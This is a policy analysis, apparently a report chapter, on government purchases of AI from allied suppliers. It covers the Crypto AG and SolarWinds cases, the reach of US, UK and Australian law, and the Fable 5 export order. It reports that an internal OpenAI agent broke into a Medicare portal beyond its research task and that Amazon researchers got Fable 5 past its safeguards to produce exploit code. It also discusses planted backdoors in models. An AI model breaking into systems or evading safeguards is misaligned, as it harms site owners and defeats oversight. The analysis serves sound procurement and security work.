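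## Weighing an allied supplier: shared standards and recourse

For a ministry in Canberra or London, Anthropic and OpenAI are foreign companies from an allied country. People who favour allied suppliers argue that an ally has less motive to sabotage the buyer, that shared standards and joint testing make defects easier to find, and that a wronged buyer can seek recourse by suing, complaining to a regulator, summoning the supplier before a parliament or acting through diplomats. All three claims are true up to a point, but these advantages help least against a well-hidden fault, which is what a buyer worried about sabotage fears most.

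### The case for buying from an ally

The argument that an ally has less motive for sabotage starts from shared interests. Australian and American forces operate together and the two governments share intelligence, so an American agency that disabled an Australian ministry's AI system would weaken its own partner. The sabotage would also hurt American industry if anyone found out. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, warns that every visible cut-off or forced disclosure gives allies another reason to replace American technology, and that some may eventually turn to Chinese products. He wants allies to keep buying American AI, but under rules that limit what the US government can do through it.

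Suppliers add a political version of the argument. A briefing by the Australian Department of Finance describes an OpenAI initiative for foreign governments that aims, among other things, to build a broad coalition for "US-built democratic AI". This is a sales pitch, but it draws on a serious idea, that an official in a democracy who orders the sabotage of a friendly customer has to worry about journalists, judges and the next government.

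The argument about standards is that allied security agencies jointly do much of the checking a buyer would otherwise have to do. They publish common advice, accept one another's test certificates and evaluate models jointly, so a small country benefits from laboratories it could not afford on its own. A supplier that sells in several allied markets also faces several groups of inspectors, any of which may find a problem the others missed.

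Supporters argue that allied courts offer buyers better recourse than Chinese courts. A buyer can in principle pursue a Chinese supplier too, because China has joined the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 states enforce foreign arbitration awards. But few buyers would expect a Chinese court to rule against a company for doing what the security services wanted. American judges sometimes rule against their own government on national security, as the California court did when it set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

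### What the agreements between allies provide

The eight agencies' AI guidance gives buyers in different countries the same questions to ask, but it isn't binding. Joint testing produces more concrete results. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which examined how well the model could carry out a cyber attack.

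The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

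*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out two limits of the comparison. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, so the results do not describe the versions customers receive. Kimi K3's overall score is based on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

The evaluation helps a buyer judge what an attacker could do with Kimi K3, but not whether somebody planted a fault in the model, because the institutes report no search for hidden triggers. It also weakens the case for counting joint testing as an advantage of allied suppliers. The model was Chinese, and an Australian ministry could read the results for free whether it bought from Moonshot or OpenAI.

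An allied supplier can offer testers better access. Outsiders cannot normally switch off the safeguards around a closed model without the developer's help. A developer willing to give that help might also let an allied institute scan the weights for backdoors, which customers cannot do with a hosted model. Allied governments would do well to ask for such scans. For now, they cooperate mostly on evaluation methods. According to UK AISI, an international network of AI measurement bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations.

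Mutual recognition saves buyers from repeating tests that an ally has already done. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept security certificates from one another's approved schemes for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Recognition normally covers only the lower levels of scrutiny, where evaluators do not have to read the source code, and each certificate applies to one version of a product. Both limits are a problem for language models, because their faults are in the weights and suppliers may replace them within months. Allies also have no certificate to recognise that a large model is free of backdoors, because there is no accepted test for this.

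Other agreements deal with delivery. The Pentagon has signed security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen allies, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, that let each side ask the other to prioritise urgent defence orders. The American government can compel its companies to give such orders priority, while many partners rely on companies that have volunteered. The arrangements could help an ally get processors in a shortage, but they are not legally binding and do not oblige the United States to keep exporting.

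The United States also has reciprocal defence-procurement agreements with more than two dozen countries. Each side waives its buy-national rules for the other's defence companies, which gives a ministry more suppliers to choose from. Similarly, the EU's draft cloud rules would allow the Commission to certify non-European providers, according to Chavez.

The closest thing to an AI supply guarantee that Chavez describes is an American promise to keep supplying the United Arab Emirates with American chips as long as it observes the agreed security terms. The promise is not a law, and a later administration could drop it, although officials called it "ironclad" and Chavez thinks that breaking such a public commitment without a compelling reason would have serious consequences.

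All these supply agreements help an ally get the product, but they don't require anyone to show that it is sound. A government that has compromised a product also has good reason to deliver it promptly.

### Motive: Crypto AG and its friendly customers

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. Miller's (2020) Washington Post investigation, *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, revealed how the CIA had read the messages of allies and adversaries for decades. It drew on a classified CIA history, whose writers boasted, in a passage reprinted by the Daily Herald, that foreign governments "were paying good money" to the United States and West Germany.

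The US National Security Agency had made sure the machines' encryption was weak enough for it to break, even though they appeared to scramble messages at random, as Gizmodo Australia explains. This was a clear case of sabotage, since the weakness was deliberate and the machines otherwise worked normally. A customer could have used one for years without noticing anything, as could happen with a backdoored AI model.

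At least 62 countries bought the machines, including Japan, South Korea and Italy. Passages of the Washington Post story reproduced by Wccftech also list Spain, Greece and Turkey as targets, all of which were NATO members for at least part of the operation. The Germans were taken aback by how willing the Americans were to spy on all but their closest allies.

An ally may not want to break a friend's systems but may still want to read its messages. It may want to know the friend's position before a trade negotiation, or learn about a third country from the friend's embassy reports. The buyer should therefore rate an ally's motive separately for each kind of sabotage. The alliance is a good reason to lower the rating for a fault that makes a power grid fail, but a much weaker reason to lower it for a fault that copies a foreign ministry's drafts to somebody else.

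The closeness of the alliance also seems to matter. If the Americans did spare their closest allies, the episode is more reassuring for the United Kingdom than for Italy or Japan. But a ministry may use a system for ten years, and relations between governments can change much faster.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. An intelligence service that wants to reach careful buyers has to work through a supplier they trust, so a supplier with a good reputation is a more attractive place to hide a fault. Buyers can also become less careful about checking a supplier they trust. So although an ally has less motive to sabotage a buyer's systems, it may have a better opportunity to do so.

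An ordinary ownership check would not have revealed that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG. It would have shown, correctly, that the company was based in neutral Switzerland. The Swiss intelligence service had known of the foreign involvement since 1993, according to a parliamentary statement quoted by SecurityWeek, but Swissinfo reports that the ministers in office in autumn 2019 learned of it only then. Before that, a Swiss minister could have assured a customer in good faith that the company was independent. The investigators' report, published by the Swiss Parliament (2020), criticises the intelligence service for playing down the affair's relevance to its present work instead of clarifying the legal position.

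A buyer cannot infer from one Cold War operation how often allies do this. Cipher machines were an unusually good target because customers used them for the messages they most wanted to protect. A spy would gain very little from an AI system that summarises newspapers, but one that drafts cabinet papers is closer to the Crypto AG case.

### Standards: how SolarWinds delivered a Russian backdoor

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Many American government agencies and large firms had installed it, and allied buyers were not suspicious of its country of origin. In 2019 intruders entered the company's network. The American and British governments later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

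The intruders placed malware on the machines that built Orion. Whenever a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key and published it as an ordinary update from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who chose a much smaller group of victims for further intrusion, including nine American federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

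Checking only the supplier, whether by certificate, signature or country, would not have stopped this. The company was American, its signature was genuine and its customers had good reason to trust it. As with Amazon Q, the supplier delivered the attacker's code through its own release process. A buyer who tested the update for a week would probably have approved it, because the backdoor might still have been dormant.

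Nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, when the American security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own tools. FireEye published ways to recognise it, so customers in many countries could search their networks for the same signs. Allied cooperation helps most in this situation, because once one victim has found a fault, the others can find it in days, but someone still has to notice it first.

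Testing in several countries improves the chance of finding a planted fault only if the testers run different tests. If three laboratories each had a 30% chance of finding the fault and worked independently, the chance that at least one found it would be about 66%. If all three ran the same agreed test, the chance could stay at 30%. Common standards make results comparable, but a saboteur can also learn from them which tests to pass. Allied institutes should therefore agree on how to report their results but keep some of their methods different and secret.

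SolarWinds also shows how much risk remains when the supplier is an ally. To use invented figures, suppose a buyer estimates an 8% risk that a hostile government planted a fault in a supplier's model and a 2% risk of sabotage by outside intruders or disloyal employees, for a total of about 10%. Switching to an allied supplier might cut the government risk to 0.5%, but the other 2% stays, so the total is about 2.5%. Most of the remaining risk may then come from people unconnected to the ally's government, and the buyer needs to focus on guarding against them.

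### Recourse: the OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was an intrusion rather than sabotage. OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in, and nobody has suggested that it tampered with a product it had sold. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was involved as a website owner rather than a customer, so it had no purchase contract to rely on. But the incident is a good test of how much an allied government can get from an American AI company after something goes wrong.

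OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI's notice to the agency, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A minister tabled almost a hundred pages of correspondence in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses those pages to reconstruct most of the following dates.

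| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline. |
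| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it publicly. |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary committee. |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review. |

OpenAI therefore told the Australian government 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its own staff knew. After receiving the email, the Australian side took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, partly because the agency had rated the incident's impact as low. A government that wants prompt warnings from its suppliers has to give them a contact who will read the message and pass it on.

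At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September ministers had described the contacts with three other sites as normal use of public information.

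Besides expressing regret, Kwon described changes at OpenAI. The company had begun monitoring models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm if they used the internet in ways they should not. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The company was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. These changes are improvements if they work, but the committee had only OpenAI's word for them.

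Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had asked him and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in writing to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel an executive who stays in California to appear.

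In September, Prime Minister Albanese said the inquiry would look into possible criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)), and several Australian experts called for a prosecution. By 10 November it was clear that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

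The reason is less clear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, and that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics is an aggregator that compiles its stories partly with AI, so its account needs confirmation. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law.

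Australia's main response is new legislation, which the government plans to introduce in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that it would create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties and require companies to report incidents, which is now voluntary. The review also proposed protections for companies that report promptly. Ministers are considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. But on reporting and criminal law, the review recommends only that officials consider these measures. The government has not published the full review, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

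Within two months of the email, Australia had an apology, a partial explanation, a faster warning about the next incident and plans for a law. The published accounts mention no fine or compensation, but Australia still got more from OpenAI than Italy's regulator got from DeepSeek. DeepSeek did cooperate with South Korea, though, so the alliance may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI has opened an office in Australia and wants government business there, so it had a commercial reason to send someone to apologise.

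All of this recourse began with an email from OpenAI, and a saboteur would not have sent one. If a supplier had deliberately planted a fault in a ministry's model, the ministry would have had to find the fault itself before it could summon anyone.

### What recourse cannot give a buyer

A buyer who has found a fault in an American supplier's model still has to show that somebody put it there on purpose. Evidence is easier to get in American courts than in most others, because a claimant can demand an opponent's internal documents. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, also lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask an American court for documents or testimony from people in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad, so a buyer who agrees to such arbitration cannot use it to get evidence. The documents may not exist, and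 if an intelligence agency was involved, the American government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of court.

A buyer that cannot prove intent can usually recover only the damages its contract allows. Suppose a ministry pays $2 million a year for a model, the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and a planted fault costs the ministry $40 million. The ministry can recover at most 5% of its loss. Many legal systems do not let a company cap its liability for its own fraud, so proof that the supplier deliberately sabotaged the model might remove the cap, but the ministry is less likely to have that proof than any other evidence. If an outside intruder planted the fault, the cap would probably still apply. After the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered customers' networks, the company paid $26 million to settle a lawsuit, but the money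 was for shareholders who had lost on their investment, not for those customers.

The prospect of lawsuits and lost sales may still deter a supplier from sabotage. The deterrent is strongest for a company with many customers and a reputation to protect. It does less to deter a rogue employee who expects to stay hidden, and almost nothing to deter a foreign intelligence service, which does not pay the supplier's damages.

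Customers have the least recourse when a supplier was obeying its own government. Chavez explains that a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers in allied countries, including governments, got no notice and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A customer that sued the American government instead would have to overcome its immunity from many lawsuits and judges' reluctance to second-guess it on national security. An allied ministry can at least complain through its embassy, but a private hospital in Adelaide that depends on the same model has to persuade its own government to complain for it.

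## Checking what an ally's government can order its AI companies to do

A buyer may have nobody to sue if an American government order stops its service, so it needs to find out before signing what the supplier's government could order. Orders to cut off a service, disclose information or modify a system rest on different laws, so the buyer can't infer anything about the others from a supplier's assurance about one.

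| Power | Legal basis | Who must comply | Does the customer find out? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off by sanctions | US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | American people and companies | The target's name goes on a public list. Others who depend on the target's account get no notice. | The president must declare a national emergency. The target can petition or sue. |
| Cut-off by export controls | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone supplying controlled American technology | Usually from the supplier | Commerce can grant licences. The act excludes most ordinary court review. |
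| Disclosure by warrant | US Stored Communications Act, as the CLOUD Act amended it in 2018 | Providers under American jurisdiction | From the provider, unless a court orders silence | A judge must find probable cause of a crime. |
| Disclosure for intelligence | Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | American communications and cloud providers | No | Targets must be foreigners abroad. A court approves the programme, not each target. |
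| Direct collection | US Executive Order 12333 | Nobody, because the agencies collect the data themselves | No | Rules set by the president and the agencies |
| Modification in the UK | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators, including foreign ones with British users | Only if a minister lets the provider tell | A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve. |
| Modification in Australia | Assistance and Access Act 2018 | Communications providers with users in Australia | Generally no; unauthorised disclosure is a crime | Two ministers must approve, and the notice must not create a systemic weakness. |

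The British and Australian rows matter even to a customer with an American supplier, because both laws can bind foreign companies that serve local users. A buyer should therefore list every country with legal power over the supplier, starting with the supplier's headquarters country.

### How a cut-off order works

Under sanctions law, the US Treasury puts a person or organisation on a list, making it illegal for American companies to do business with them. Export controls apply to products instead. The Commerce Department can require a licence to supply American technology to certain countries, for certain uses or to certain types of user, and Chavez points out that these types can be based on nationality.

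The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without the public notice that normally precedes a new regulation, so a buyer who monitors published rules may have no warning. An export control can also cut off every foreign customer from a product on the same day, whereas sanctions usually cut off one customer.

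### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. The same day, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Amazon researchers then got past Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

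The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce would allow exceptions only by licence. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

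The order also affected products that did not carry Anthropic's name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that called the models in the background. A tool that automatically adopted the newest Claude model could have switched to Fable on 9 June and failed three days later, even though its owner had never chosen Fable.

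Lobbying did not restore allied governments' access. The British government spent the following weekend pressing for an exemption, but the White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an open letter against the restrictions, which more than 100 senior American and allied cyber-security experts had signed within a week.

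On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce partly lifted the restrictions, allowing a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The group contained over 100 organisations, all of them American, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). So a French engineer at one of these companies could use Mythos again, but the French government could not. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

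Ordinary allied customers thus lost Fable for nearly three weeks, and those who wanted Mythos waited longer. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away within days, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. On 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU's cyber-security agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

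The order does not explain all of that delay, because Commerce had withdrawn it more than two months earlier. Suppliers and governments also restrict access without a formal order. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, though the article does not show that Washington had told it to. A government that relies on its own institute's tests can lose them if a supplier decides not to give the institute access.

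### Whether the order was justified

The government said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyber attacks. An official told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the technology had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic had helped this argument earlier by publicly calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cyber-security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company describing its product as a munition should expect people to believe it.

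Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the letter gave no details of the threat. It later reviewed Amazon's report and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, so an outside laboratory should repeat those tests. If Anthropic's findings are right, the order could not keep this ability from an adversary, because American officials cannot take Kimi away from the Chinese company that makes it.

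The outcome of the dispute also supports Anthropic's view that a smaller measure would have been enough. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce then lifted the controls. The government could answer that it needed time to examine the problem and could not assume on 12 June that a repair would take only two weeks. That would justify an emergency pause, but it is a weaker reason for refusing access to every allied government while restoring Mythos to more than 100 American organisations.

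Commerce's legal authority is also open to doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously justify cutting off a bank in London.

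Under the letter, using a hosted model also counted as an export, even though the weights stayed on the supplier's computers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers' remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt the department already has that power.

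No court decided whether Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short cut-off is hard to challenge because the customer's service may come back before a judge can rule, so Commerce can try the same method again.

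In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting computing power in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply to chips already in a data centre that later takes on such a customer.

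The rule also requires licences to send certain chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It regulates computing power, so it does not settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export. But a buyer whose model runs in Singapore now has a second American decision to worry about, because its host may need a licence to get more chips even if the model itself is free of controls.

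### The prosecutor's email

An order aimed at one person can endanger their employer. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan later lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted for the court.

Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. The company later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the whole service. Chavez, who recounts the episode, calls it a rare example. If the reports are right, the court formally made the decision but had little choice.

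A buyer investigating a past cut-off should ask who closed the account, what the supplier told the customer beforehand, and whether the supplier can suspend one user without disconnecting the others. A ministry whose minister might be sanctioned faces a different risk than one that publishes weather forecasts, even if both use the same model from the same company.

The threat of an order is sometimes enough to make a company give in. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was already fighting its own regulator. According to Chavez, MBaer dropped its appeal the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never made the measure final. No official count of cut-off orders would therefore include this case.

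### Warrants for a customer's data

Until 2018, it was unclear whether an American warrant covered data that an American company kept abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court had sided with it. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. An American warrant can therefore cover data in an American company's Frankfurt data centre.

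Investigators can get the content of communications only if a judge finds probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. This requirement makes the act a poor tool for general snooping on an allied ministry. But the warrant goes to the provider, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer. Justice Department guidance from 2017 favours asking the customer for the data first, Chavez notes, but such guidance leaves prosecutors with discretion.

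In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. How much a supplier could hand over depends partly on how long it keeps prompts. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention of customer data for use of Fable so that it could investigate jailbreaks. This also means that a warrant could force it to hand over a month of a ministry's questions.

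A provider can resist by asking the court to narrow or cancel the demand. Chavez reports that the large cloud companies do this, and that Google took its objection to secret orders for business customers' data as far as a federal appeals court. The customer benefits from such challenges but cannot direct them, because it may not know about them.

### Surveillance for foreign intelligence

A ministry has more reason to worry about Section 702, which lets American intelligence agencies compel a provider to secretly help monitor foreigners outside the United States. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the broad categories of information they want, and a special court reviews the certifications and the procedures. Agency staff then choose individual targets without needing a judge's approval for each one.

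The target does not have to be a suspected criminal. The law's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign affairs, and an ally counts as a foreign power. A trade ministry's negotiating position could fit that definition. The provider can challenge an order in the special court but cannot tell the customer about the order.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 during a dispute in Congress over its renewal. Chavez explained in July that collection could continue into 2027 under certifications already in force. A buyer should check whether Congress has since renewed the law, but should not treat the lapse as a reason to put sensitive records in an American service. Even if collection stopped for a time, a five-year contract signed in 2026 would outlast the gap.

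Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence collection that needs no help from a provider, such as tapping a cable abroad or breaking into a network. A supplier whose data was collected this way could truthfully report that it had received no order and handed over nothing. The buyer's defence is encryption and ordinary network security. The supplier's nationality matters less, since an agency can also attack a European company.

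President Biden's Executive Order 14086 restricted both kinds of surveillance in 2022. Agencies must show that collection is necessary and proportionate, and people from approved countries can complain to a review court. But the order lists understanding a foreign government's intentions as a legitimate reason to collect, so it doesn't forbid spying on an ally's officials. A later president could also revoke it. Chavez adds that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* raises doubts about whether the people who apply these safeguards are independent.

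### How often providers hand data over

The companies' own figures suggest that they rarely disclose a foreign organisation's files under a criminal warrant. Amazon's cloud division said in 2025 that it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. In its report for the second half of 2025, which Chavez cites, Microsoft disclosed that it had handed over content belonging to a European business customer. Both companies serve a very large number of organisations, so a typical buyer's yearly risk from these warrants is small.

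These reports have large gaps. American law lets companies publish counts of national security demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and only after a delay. A company that reports 0 to 499 may have received none or several hundred. The reports also include sealed orders in their totals without describing them, so a foreign ministry cannot tell whether any concerned a customer like itself.

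The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported about 292,000 targets under Section 702 for 2024. The total includes people of interest for terrorism, cyber attacks, drug trafficking and much else, and a target need not use an AI product. A buyer cannot use this figure to estimate how likely its own data are to be collected, but it does show that the few criminal warrants a company receives are the wrong measure of American access to foreign data.

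Microsoft's testimony in France is more useful to a buyer than a low count of past disclosures. In June 2025 a senator asked the legal director of its French subsidiary whether he could guarantee, under oath, that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, and added that this had never happened. A buyer can ask its own supplier the same question and should be suspicious of an unqualified guarantee.

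### What the British and Australian agreements change

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Before the UK agreement, a British detective who wanted messages from an American company normally had to go through the US Justice Department, which could take months.

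Both agreements cover serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Under the British one, American orders may not target British public bodies, companies registered in Britain or people in Britain. This protects a British ministry only from orders made under the agreement. American prosecutors keep their other powers, including serving an ordinary warrant on a provider in California.

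The agreements do give providers one extra defence. A provider can ask an American court to cancel a warrant for a foreign customer's data if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has such an agreement. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. A provider with an Italian customer can also raise a conflict of laws, but must rely on older and vaguer principles.

The United Kingdom has used its agreement with the United States far more than the United States has. The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 orders to American providers, while American authorities had sent 63 to British ones. A buyer in a third country, such as a Japanese company using an American model, should therefore consider the possibility of a British order as well as an American warrant, although the British would generally have to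 notify Japan.

Neither agreement limits surveillance under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333, or prevents a cut-off. A supplier who cites the CLOUD Act agreement as proof that a service is safe has therefore addressed only some of the risks.

### Orders to change the product

In the United Kingdom, a technical capability notice can require an operator to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. The minister issuing the notice must consider it necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it. The operator may ask for a review but cannot reveal the notice without permission. Since a 2024 change in the law, it also cannot make relevant changes to its systems during a review.

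In the best-known case, the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside the United Kingdom. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users later that month and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Ministers refused to confirm that the order existed, but the tribunal rejected their request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

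American officials objected to the notice, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported a new notice limited to British users. The dispute shows that a large company backed by a powerful government can resist. It also shows how little customers may learn, since they saw Apple withdraw a security feature but the company could not legally tell them whether a notice was the reason.

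Australia's 2018 act has three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary, and a company that agrees to help is protected from civil liability. A technical assistance notice compels a company to use an ability it already has, and a technical capability notice compels it to build a new one. In the act's early years, the published figures, which cover police but not intelligence agencies, showed dozens of voluntary requests and no capability notices.

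None of the three may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The company must also avoid endangering the security of other people's information. A company that receives a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge.

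This bar helps a supplier's other customers more than it helps the target. Suppose an agency wants a hosted model to record every prompt from one organisation. The supplier would have a strong argument that the notice was unlawful if complying meant logging every customer's prompts and weakening their security. That argument would be much harder to make if the supplier could send only the target's prompts to a separate copy of the model that keeps a log. This is easy with hosted models, since the supplier already decides which version serves each account.

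Compelled modification comes closest to lawful sabotage because the customer gets a product that secretly leaks information, even though an official has approved the change and may have a good reason, such as a terrorism investigation. A buyer that found the altered copy might accuse the supplier of a crime, and the supplier might be unable to defend itself without disclosing the government's notice, which would be a crime.

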